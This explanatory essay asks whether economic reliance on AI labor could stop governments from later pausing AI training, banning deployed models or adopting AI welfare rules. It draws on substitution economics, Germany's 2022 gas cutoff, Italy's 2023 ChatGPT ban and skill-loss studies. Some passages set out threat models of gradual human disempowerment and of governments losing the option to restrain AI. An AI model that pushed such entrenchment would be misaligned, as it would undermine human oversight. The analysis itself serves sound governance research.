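# Could economic dependence on AI labor block later safety restrictions?

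## The argument that reliance on AI could rule out later restrictions

AI labor is work that AI systems do in place of people, or that nobody would do without them. Companies use it to write code, answer customers and draft contracts. Governments may later want to restrict it. They might decide that the next models would be too dangerous to build, or come to believe that some AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. The worry is that by then the economy may depend so heavily on AI labor that no government can pause AI development, ban the systems already in use or make companies treat them well.

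An economy depends on an input when losing it would do serious damage and replacing it would take a long time. Electricity meets this definition. Wide use alone is not enough, since nearly every office has a coffee machine but hardly any would close without one.

Some writers on AI welfare warn that AI could become as entrenched as factory farming. In AI governance, Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to impose restraint if they come to want it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep that option open.

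### The steps of the argument

The argument has several steps. As AI systems take over more of the work, withdrawing them becomes costly, and the people who would lose by withdrawal gain political weight. Voters and officials come to see withdrawal as unthinkable, and a restriction that would once have cost little fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which is about extinction and collapse, sets a sensible rule for arguments of this kind. Each step needs its own support, and evidence for one step does not support the others.

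Ordinary commercial motives are enough for AI to take over more of the work, without anyone planning for dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe these motives in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision has to compete with firms that do not. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, and AI systems bring few costs of that kind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls AI a general substitute for human labor rather than a substitute for particular jobs, and thinks that slow adoption in some industries will only delay its effects.

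Withdrawing from AI becomes difficult only if the alternatives disappear. A company that hands its bookkeeping to an AI system but keeps its bookkeepers can quickly return the work to them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation in general proves little while people keep replacement options and the authority to use them. Kulveit and colleagues explain how those options might disappear. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, so it starts to decline before the AI arrives. In software, dependence could go further. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which an organization builds its tests, tools and staff skills around particular AI models. It then needs those models to make and change its programs as well as to run them.

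Some of this dependence is only on a single supplier. A customer of one AI company can switch to another, at a price, but a ban on all of them would remove that option. Lock-in, where past investment and habit make it much harder to change course, can also occur even if the AI isn't especially good. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others.

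The next step in the argument is that money becomes political influence. This requires an entrenched interest, meaning a group whose income depends on a practice and which has the political means to defend it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that AI owners' economic power becomes political power, which then feeds back into decisions about technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same loop and cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, since it spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes.

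They also argue that reliance on AI could rule out later restrictions by changing how the state is funded. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so for now the economy needs people both as buyers and as workers. If AI replaces the workers, wages stop being households' main source of income, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits. Governments would then have less reason to heed their citizens, much like those that depend on oil revenue. Redistribution does not fully solve this, because people who live on state payments have lost one means of influencing the state.

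Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than before, while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment may make later restrictions harder to impose, because growth looks healthy and few people see anything to restrict. The argument is conceptual, however. The steady labor share that the paper cites describes the economy before such a shift and is not evidence that the shift has begun. People who lose work to AI can also still vote, and Barnett expects job losses to offset some of the public support for AI.

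The claim that withdrawal becomes unthinkable is the least supported link in the argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* conjectures that present values and procedures could become harder to change if AI systems were both deeply embedded in society and highly persuasive. People can still want to withdraw when doing so would be very expensive, so a high cost alone does not establish this claim.

The last step of the chain assumes that the restriction was easy to impose at the start. Amodei's essay gives a reason to doubt this. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the bleakest in the essay, Amodei describes AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain at all. His reason is the money to be made, trillions of dollars a year. The prospect of that money can lead people to resist restrictions long before anyone depends on AI. If Amodei is right,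 resistance begins early, and a government loses less by waiting than the chain implies.

### A pause, a ban and welfare protections

Restrictions on AI would hurt an AI-dependent economy to very different degrees, depending on whether they limit training, which creates a model, or inference, which is running the finished model to do work. A pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models. The economy would lose the improvements it was expecting, but if existing models kept running, they would still write code and answer customers. A ban on running existing models would take away the labor itself.

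Barnett proposes a regime based on this difference. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, keep track of new chips, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. Running today's models would stay legal, so states would give up less materially and face less political opposition. A limit on training is also easier to enforce than a limit on use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, while a handful can run it afterwards, so inspectors are far more likely to find the training.

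This cheaper form of restraint works only until a sufficiently dangerous model exists. Barnett would allow inference because he judges that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous", meaning able to cause catastrophic harm, to help build other models that could, or to do either after modification. Once such a model exists, governments have to monitor inference as well, even on quite small clusters. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

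The regime also depends on states trusting the monitoring. If they cannot confirm that a rival's chips are only running old models, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors check. That would make the pause close to a ban, with similar economic costs. A pause that worked as intended would still hurt investors, even if no current user noticed a difference, because they are paying for data centers on the assumption that models will keep improving.

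Barnett's subject does not include welfare protections, which are rules that limit how people may treat AI systems for the systems' own sake. The economic cost of these protections depends on what they require. A rule that companies must keep the files of retired models would only take some storage. A rule that let AI systems refuse tasks, or capped the hours they run, would reduce the supply of labor, which would do more economic damage as the economy came to rely on that labor. Dependence therefore threatens some welfare protections about as much as it threatens a ban, but barely affects others.

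### Impossible, or only more expensive

Barnett lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development, in four groups. The first concerns hardware, where governments lose track of AI chips or cannot trust the devices that monitor them. The second concerns the limit on training, which stops working if better algorithms need less computing power or if developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites. The third is the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The fourth is political feasibility, which includes dependence on AI and company influence. Barnett also rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse. The table gives his ratings for the political group and, for contrast, for some of the pathways he considers hardest to reverse.

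| Pathway | Group | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Societal dependence and public support | Political feasibility | Difficult |
| AI company influence | Political feasibility | Reversible |
| States refuse international verification | Political feasibility | Reversible |
| Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Political feasibility | Reversible |
| Geopolitical changes | Political feasibility | Difficult |
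| Continued algorithmic progress | Limit on training | Almost impossible |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Release of a catastrophically dangerous model | Dangerous models | Almost impossible |

Barnett gives the worst rating to five of the fifteen pathways, all of them technical, though these ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. Barnett also lists the trends that might remove the ability to restrain AI altogether, rather than just make restraint harder: the spread of chips, advances in distributed training, the automation of AI research and the building of dangerous models. Economic dependence is not on the list. Barnett is alarmed that the opportunity to restrict AI is closing, but this account suggests that economic dependence mostly makes it harder to act.

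The rating for company influence may be too optimistic. Barnett's own table of interactions lists dependence and company influence as each making the other worse. A government that wanted to reverse that influence would have to do so while relying on the companies' products, which is harder than acting before it depends on them.

Restrictions could become so expensive that no elected government would adopt them, which people would ordinarily call impossible. This differs from strict impossibility because the costs can fall, for example if substitutes appear, owners accept compensation, or a law takes effect over ten years instead of one. No similar measures can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett expects the immediate costs of restraint to be smaller than the risks of carrying on, even in a dependent society, but people can see only the costs. He also doesn't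 know of a clear point of no return, so he wants governments to take inexpensive preparatory steps now, such as tracking chips.

### Growth as a reason not to pause

Opponents of a pause can use the same premise to argue against one. Simple growth models predict that AI able to stand in for human workers would raise economic growth about tenfold. Amodei has suggested that sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. At such rates, AI would soon account for most new technology and most gains in living standards. Advocates of a pause often say they support growth and make an exception only for AI. Their opponents answer that this becomes less believable as AI comes to account for most growth. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but most later progress depended on it.

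The comparison with pausing electricity in 1880 is useful for showing how much a pause on AI might forgo, but it is a poor guide to the effects of dependence. Hardly any home or factory ran on electric power in 1880, so a pause would have switched off almost nothing. People would have lost future growth, largely without knowing what they were missing. A ban on electricity a century later would have stopped hospitals and water pumps the same day. A pause on AI training that spares existing models would resemble the 1880 pause, at least in its immediate effects. A ban on inference would become more like the later ban as reliance on AI grows.

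One reply to the electricity argument is that growth would continue even if models were frozen at their current level, because companies have barely begun to adapt existing models to their possible uses, especially in robotics. One participant in the debate expects growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI capability stopped improving in 2027, though this is a personal forecast with no published model behind it. The counter-reply is that a pause would hold back robotics too. The most prominent proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers need to train their machines and to generate practice data in simulation. Robot makers would still be hurt, though less than the makers of language models, because a shortage of data holds robotics back more than a shortage of computing power does.

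The two sides are partly talking about different laws. A cap on the size of training runs leaves much more room for adapting old models than a cap on chips does, so it will reduce growth less. Other critics don't dispute the growth figures but argue that lower GDP is worth a notably smaller chance that AI kills everyone. That disagreement is about how large the chance is, which estimates of economic dependence on AI can't settle.

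### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this worry in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young, society could still change its course, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is because the technology has by then become part of the "economics and social fabric" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

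Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, attribute it to technologies that have come to depend on one another, which keeps each on its existing path. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more emphasis on the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. The argument about AI labor uses both mechanisms.

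AI fits the late half of the dilemma better than the early half, because researchers were warning about dangerous AI well before any economy depended on it. A government that fails to act early therefore cannot claim complete ignorance. The dilemma applies more closely to welfare protections for AI systems. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether these systems are moral patients, and if good evidence ever emerges, it may well come after they have become indispensable.

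Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite his dilemma but engage much less with the rest of the work, much of which is about keeping decisions correctable. Its central quantity is the "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure all raise it, and the work's examples include nuclear power and the space shuttle. Many small units and a range of alternatives keep it low. The data centers that train frontier models look expensive to correct by this standard. This conflicts with Barnett's preference for keeping AI chips in a few large sites because inspectors can watch them. Concentrating the chips makes a restriction enforceable, but the large amount of capital invested in those sites also makes the restriction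 harder to impose.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real and common, but that experience refutes the extreme claim that late control is impossible. Advocates of regulation often lost the first round or two, but tended to win later, as the damage grew and engineers showed that cleaner methods worked at moderate cost. Cars, for example, were cleaned up only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Late control can succeed only if the environment can tolerate the damage in the meantime, and the article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, a description that fits AI fairly well. Regulators also made manufacturers build cleaner cars while letting people keep driving. That is an encouraging precedent for rules about how companies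 use AI labor, but a much weaker one for a law that would take the labor away.

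## What it costs an economy to give up an input it relies on

A law that took AI labor away would shrink the economy. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP. Economists use this theorem to quickly estimate the loss from giving up an input, by multiplying the input's share of total costs by the fraction withdrawn. If AI labor made up 5% of costs and a law removed a tenth of it, output would fall by about 0.5%.

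The rule works because companies buy an input until one more unit would earn them no more than it costs, so the price shows what the last unit is worth. A small cut takes away only those last units, which is why it hardly matters how supply chains fit together or whether a substitute exists. A large cut also takes away units worth far more than their price. A hospital, for example, pays the same price for the electricity that lights its car park as for the electricity that runs its ventilators. The price is a fair guide to the damage if the hospital loses 2% of its supply, because it can turn off the car park lights, but a poor guide if it loses most of its supply.

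*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows how to correct Hulten's theorem for large shocks. The paper compares electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two should do equal damage, which hardly anyone would believe. Applying the correction to the oil shocks of the 1970s nearly tripled the estimated loss, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

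Baqaee explains the contrast in terms of spending in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021). If electricity becomes scarce, people pay far more for what is left, so its share of spending rises sharply. If Walmart runs into trouble, shoppers go elsewhere and its share falls. Baqaee and Farhi also note that it is usually hard to replace one sector's inputs with another's, but usually easy to replace one firm with another in the same sector. This suggests that losing one AI company would resemble losing Walmart, while losing all of them at once would be closer to losing electricity.

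### A worked example

The size of the correction depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Economists write it as σ. Above 1, replacement is fairly easy. Below 1 it is hard, and at zero it is impossible. A standard formula relates it to output:

Y = [(1−s) + s·x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output as a fraction of what it was before the cut, s is the input's share of costs, and x is the fraction of the input that remains. The supply of everything else stays the same. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where its limit, Y = x^s, applies instead.

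Suppose AI labor has a cost share of 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and a law removes half of it. Hulten's rule gives a loss of 2.5%. At σ = 0.5 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so the term x^(−1) equals 2 and the bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05. The outer exponent is also −1, so output falls to 1/1.05 of its old level, a loss of about 4.8%. The table gives the losses for other elasticities and for a much deeper cut.

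| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output lost if half the input goes | Output lost if 90% of the input goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 79% |

For a halving of the input, Hulten's rule is reasonably accurate until σ gets quite low. For the deeper cut, the estimates depend mainly on σ and range from a bad recession to economic collapse. If the law removes the input entirely, the formula gives zero output for any σ of 1 or less. In practice, people would do some of the work badly by hand and give up the rest before output reached zero, so a single fixed elasticity describes a total ban poorly.

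The loss also depends on the input's share of costs. At σ = 0.5, halving an input with a 30% share would reduce output by 23%, compared with 4.8% for an input with a 5% share. But when an input is cheap, its cost share can understate how much the economy relies on it. Suppose a firm replaces a department that cost $1 million a year with an AI system that costs $50,000. The system would be a tiny share of costs, both for the firm and in the national statistics, even if the firm could no longer do the work without it.

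### How hard AI labor would be to replace

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI labor. If AI is a general substitute for human workers, as Amodei holds, then σ should be high because human workers could also replace AI, but only while firms keep the teams and skills to take the work back. A task built around AI from the start may have no manual procedure to go back to. There may also be too few people to take over once AI systems do far more work than the human workforce ever did.

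Losing an input does less harm when people have longer to adjust, because they can find more substitutes. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, give the example of a glass furnace, which probably can't switch from gas to fuel oil overnight but may well manage it with enough notice. Similarly, a bank that lost its AI systems tomorrow might have nobody to review its loan applications, but with two years' notice it could hire and train people.

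An economy is also more flexible than the firms in it. A plant may be unable to run without gas, but its customers can buy from another plant, use a different material or import the finished product. Moll and colleagues offer two explanations for why industry leaders so often warn that an input is irreplaceable. One is that the leaders are right about their own production lines but wrongly assume that the national economy works the same way, and the other is lobbying.

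### Germany without Russian gas

Germany provided an unusually good test of such warnings in 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany was importing about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for receiving liquefied gas by ship. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published within two weeks of the invasion, estimated that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of GDP in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020.

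Industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies funded by trade unions and business associations estimated the loss at 6% to 12%. The head of an industry-financed institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't really work. The government decided to keep buying the gas.

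Russia then cut off the gas itself, reducing deliveries sharply from June 2022 and stopping the flow through the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compared the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the three previous years. The lost Russian gas amounted to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and other countries made up 33 percentage points of this loss, and Germans used about 20% less gas, which left some to put into storage. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%.

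Germany's GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. If gas had been irreplaceable, industrial production should have fallen by about as much as industry's gas use. Production fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals, but only slightly in the rest of industry. Shortages did not spread along supply chains as feared, for example from glass to bottles to medicine. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and brought it in from its plants abroad and from other producers.

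The formula above shows why a little flexibility made such a difference. Moll and colleagues use it with a cost share for gas of 1% and a cut of 20%. At σ = 0, output falls by 20%. At σ = 0.05, where gas is still extremely hard to replace, it falls by 2.7%. Bachmann and colleagues also used a rougher check that needs no elasticity. It estimates the loss by multiplying the cut, measured in logarithms, by the average of the input's spending share before and after. If gas imports fell by 30% (0.36 in logarithms) and the share rose from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss would be about 1%. The actual share rose from around 1% to around 4%. The same check could be useful for AI. If computing power ran short and customers paid several times the old price to keep their AI systems, that would be evidence of real dependence.

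*The Power of Substitution* shares two of its three authors with the forecast it assesses, so some caution is in order. Actual GDP also doesn't directly measure the loss from the cutoff, because nobody knows how Germany would have done with the gas. But growth was near zero over the period, so a 12% loss would imply that the economy was otherwise going to grow by about 12%, which is absurd. Critics have replied that Germany got through the winter only because it spent five more months filling its storage with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues calculate that if the gas had stopped at the end of March, storage would still have been about 25% full at the end of the next winter, instead of 65%. They concede that their model left out an important effect, since households facing high energy bills spend less on everything else. In later models that included this effect, the worst case was a loss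 of around 3%.

Some of the cost took longer to appear. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall* cites official figures showing that between February 2022 and March 2026, German output fell by 15.2% in energy-intensive industry and by 9.5% in industry as a whole. The statistics office attributes much of the fall in the energy-intensive sectors to higher energy prices. It is less clear how much of the wider decline has the same cause.

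The heaviest users of gas also adapted least. Alpino, Citino and Frigo (2024), in *Firms in the energy crisis*, followed Italian industrial firms whose fixed-price energy contracts ran out at different times, so some faced the new prices earlier than others. The firms did not reduce their electricity use, and they cut gas only in the second half of 2022. By then a 1% rise in price lowered gas use by about 1.1% on average, but by much less in gas-intensive firms. The firms saved gas partly by using other inputs and partly by producing less.

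German policy helped as well. The government gave households and firms a credit based on 80% of their past consumption, rather than capping the price of gas. This reduced their bills, but they still saved the full market price of each unit of gas they cut.

The German case carries over to AI only in part. Germany could buy the same product from someone else, and gas was only about 1% of its spending. A country that banned AI labor on its own would have a similar way out, since it could import software and services produced by AI abroad. Those imports would make the ban cheaper, but also rather pointless if the aim was to stop dangerous or harmful uses. If all the major economies joined the ban, there would be nowhere to import from. So the German case is strong evidence against relying on an industry's own claims about its dependence, but it can't show that a worldwide withdrawal of AI would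 be manageable.

Germany probably could have withstood an embargo in March 2022, but its government refused to impose one because it believed the warnings. Moll and colleagues think the same fear made Germany more hesitant in supporting Ukraine. A restriction can therefore fail because ministers believe what an input's users say about the economy's dependence on it, even if those users exaggerate.

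### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Governments have rarely taken AI away from people who were using it. Italy's data protection authority did so on April 1, 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, had responded to those concerns.

Programmers store and share code on GitHub, a website that keeps a public record of their work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this record to compare over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in Italy after the ban and subtracts the change in Austria and France over the same days. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of the anonymity network Tor rose, as did searches for virtual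 private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. They suspected that output fell because programmers spent time looking for ways around the ban.

The 50% figure is the fall in the likelihood that a programmer published a finished version of a program on a given day, which only about 2.4% did in normal times. It applies only to users who listed an employer or other organization. Their total activity on the site did not fall measurably, and users who listed no organization showed no effect.

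*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, in which the earlier main result disappeared. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output over the first four working days, though their routine work, such as fixing bugs, fell slightly. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. One explanation is that ChatGPT made mistakes in 2023 that beginners were slow to notice.

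Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period and got different results. *Beyond Code* followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Code output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Beginners' output had gained the most from ChatGPT in this study, which is hard to reconcile with Kreitmeir and Raschky's result. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used a different measure. They recorded whether a person did any work of a given kind on a given day, so they would miss someone who still worked every day but got less done.

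Even the 6.4% loss is modest, for good reasons. ChatGPT was only about four months old, and nobody had dismantled a team or forgotten how to program because of it. The ban removed one supplier for a month, and some people got around it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. The 6.4% is best read as a measurement from before dependence had a chance to form, so it is weak evidence of what the same order would do to a company whose AI agents now write most of its code.

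### Outages and lost skills

More recent evidence comes from small studies. Oh, Lee and colleagues (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to work without the models for four days. The participants put tasks off, dropped some altogether and accepted lower standards in their writing. Several had underestimated how long their work would take. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But participants also understood their work better, and some found that colleagues gave better help than the AI.

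Oh and colleagues did not measure output, and four days is too short for anyone to reorganize their work. People will postpone a task if they know they will have the tool back within days. The study may also understate dependence, because the people least able to do without AI are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment that takes it away. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

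Real outages would be a better test, but few researchers have measured what users lose during them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, but it did not estimate the work lost. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes the one encouraging result, from a call center that gave its staff an AI assistant. During the assistant's outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from it.

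Everyone does worse when they lose a useful tool, so a drop in performance without AI doesn't by itself show that AI has weakened a skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore defines deskilling as people doing worse without the AI than they would have if they had never used it. By that standard, the paper considers the evidence only beginning to emerge.

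The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study had only nineteen doctors, did not assign the AI at random, and compared patients who differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. It also notes that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to reduce it, and that research on earlier technologies mostly contradicts the idea that such assistance erodes skill.

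The results for beginners are a little more worrying. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI were worse at understanding code and finding errors afterward, especially if they used it passively, and they were not significantly faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be partly because weaker solvers were more likely to ask. How much people had kept thinking for themselves seemed to matter most. The interviews in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) fit this pattern, as junior recruiters in particular feared that they could not do parts of the job without AI.

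If the pattern holds, the elasticity of substitution for AI labor would fall slowly. People who learned a job before AI could go back to doing it without AI, perhaps after some practice. But as they retire, they may be replaced by people who never learned to work without it. Aviation regulators and hospitals can require practice without automation, but an ordinary firm has little reason to pay for it. None of these studies has followed workers long enough to show whether skills are being lost this way.

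### Losing improvements and losing a service

The estimates so far concern a service that people already use. A pause on training would instead deny them improvements that they don't have yet, and the difference is large when an input is hard to replace. Baqaee gives the example of electricity, where one would expect a loss of supply to hurt much more than an equal gain would help. In the worked example, with a cost share of 5% and σ = 0.2, losing half of the AI labor lowers output by 13%, while doubling it raises output by only 1.2% because other inputs become the bottleneck.

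The comparison reverses if AI labor is easy to replace. At σ = 2, doubling it raises output by 4.2% and halving it lowers output by 2.9%. People who expect AI to take over almost any job and multiply output therefore have more reason to worry about a pause than a partial withdrawal, as long as humans could still step in. People who expect AI to become a bottleneck like electricity have much more reason to worry about a withdrawal. The formula also treats better models as more of the same labor, so it may understate the benefits lost in a pause, because better models might do things that no amount of today's AI labor could.

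The costs of a ban and a pause would also arrive at different times. A ban on running models does the most damage in the first weeks, before anyone has rehired staff or rebuilt old procedures, and the damage then shrinks if the skills can be recovered. A pause costs almost nothing on the first day, but the forgone growth accumulates. If it lowered annual growth by two percentage points, output after seven years would be about 13% lower than without the pause, the same loss as from halving the AI labor at σ = 0.2.

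## How far the economy relied on AI by late 2026

By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, but most of them could probably have managed without it. The companies that build AI showed the clearest signs of dependence. Investors and some local governments also stood to lose a lot from a restriction, although their losses alone would not stop anyone from working.

### Businesses and workers

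Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share of employers that had used it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Bureau changed the question. It used to ask only about AI used "in producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI used in any business function, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The broader wording raised the measured share from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026 the Bureau also had to rename AI "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire to comply with an executive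 order, but the overall figure barely changed.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages of six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. The share of firms that use AI is therefore lower than the share of workers whose employers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. This figure may be higher partly because people use chatbots without their employer counting it.

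The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports the highest figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026. The figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, who may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. The Census figure is the better guide to the whole economy.

Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and a Federal Reserve note (2026) found that actual use matched the plan by the end of June. In the Census working paper, 22% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and in late July 2026, 21.8% were. If the share keeps growing by seven or eight percentage points a year, it will take about three more years for half of all firms to use AI at all. But dependence could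 deepen much faster inside firms that already use AI, and the survey would not detect this because it counts a firm where one person asks a chatbot to tidy up an email the same as one whose customer service runs on AI agents.

Employment is a better guide to whether firms could go back to working without AI. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms said there was no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. But over 80% of firms weren't using AI at the time. If every firm that reported a change was a user, nearly a quarter of users had changed their headcount because of AI, and about one in nine had reduced it. Most users still had roughly as many people as before, so they had people who could take the work back. These answers predate most of 2026,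 when AI agents became much more capable.

Some people use AI mainly to keep up with rivals. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, although only 22% of American respondents thought the tools would improve the quality of their work. They attribute this to incentives that reward speed and volume. A researcher who uses AI to keep up would lose less from a ban on everyone than from giving it up alone. The same is true of firms, so adding up what each user would pay to keep AI can overstate the total loss from a general ban.

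### The AI companies' own research

AI developers have handed far more of their work to AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90% of it involved at least collaboration with AI, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic: Claude Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D* (2026). Claude itself produced many of the ratings, so the precise percentages may be unreliable, but this is less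 likely to explain the growth over six months.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often its agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

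The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers interviewed for the report still criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with a sample of ideas from the work on the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

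The same report comes close to measuring dependence directly. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A typical respondent thus thought a team of six with agents was worth about as much as a team of ten without them. If a team's output with agents is proportional to its size, losing the agents would reduce its output by about 40%, far more than programmers lost when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. But the question was hypothetical, the respondents work for a company that sells these agents, and three months is too short to show how well a team could reorganize. The answer also implies that the team of ten could still do research without agents.

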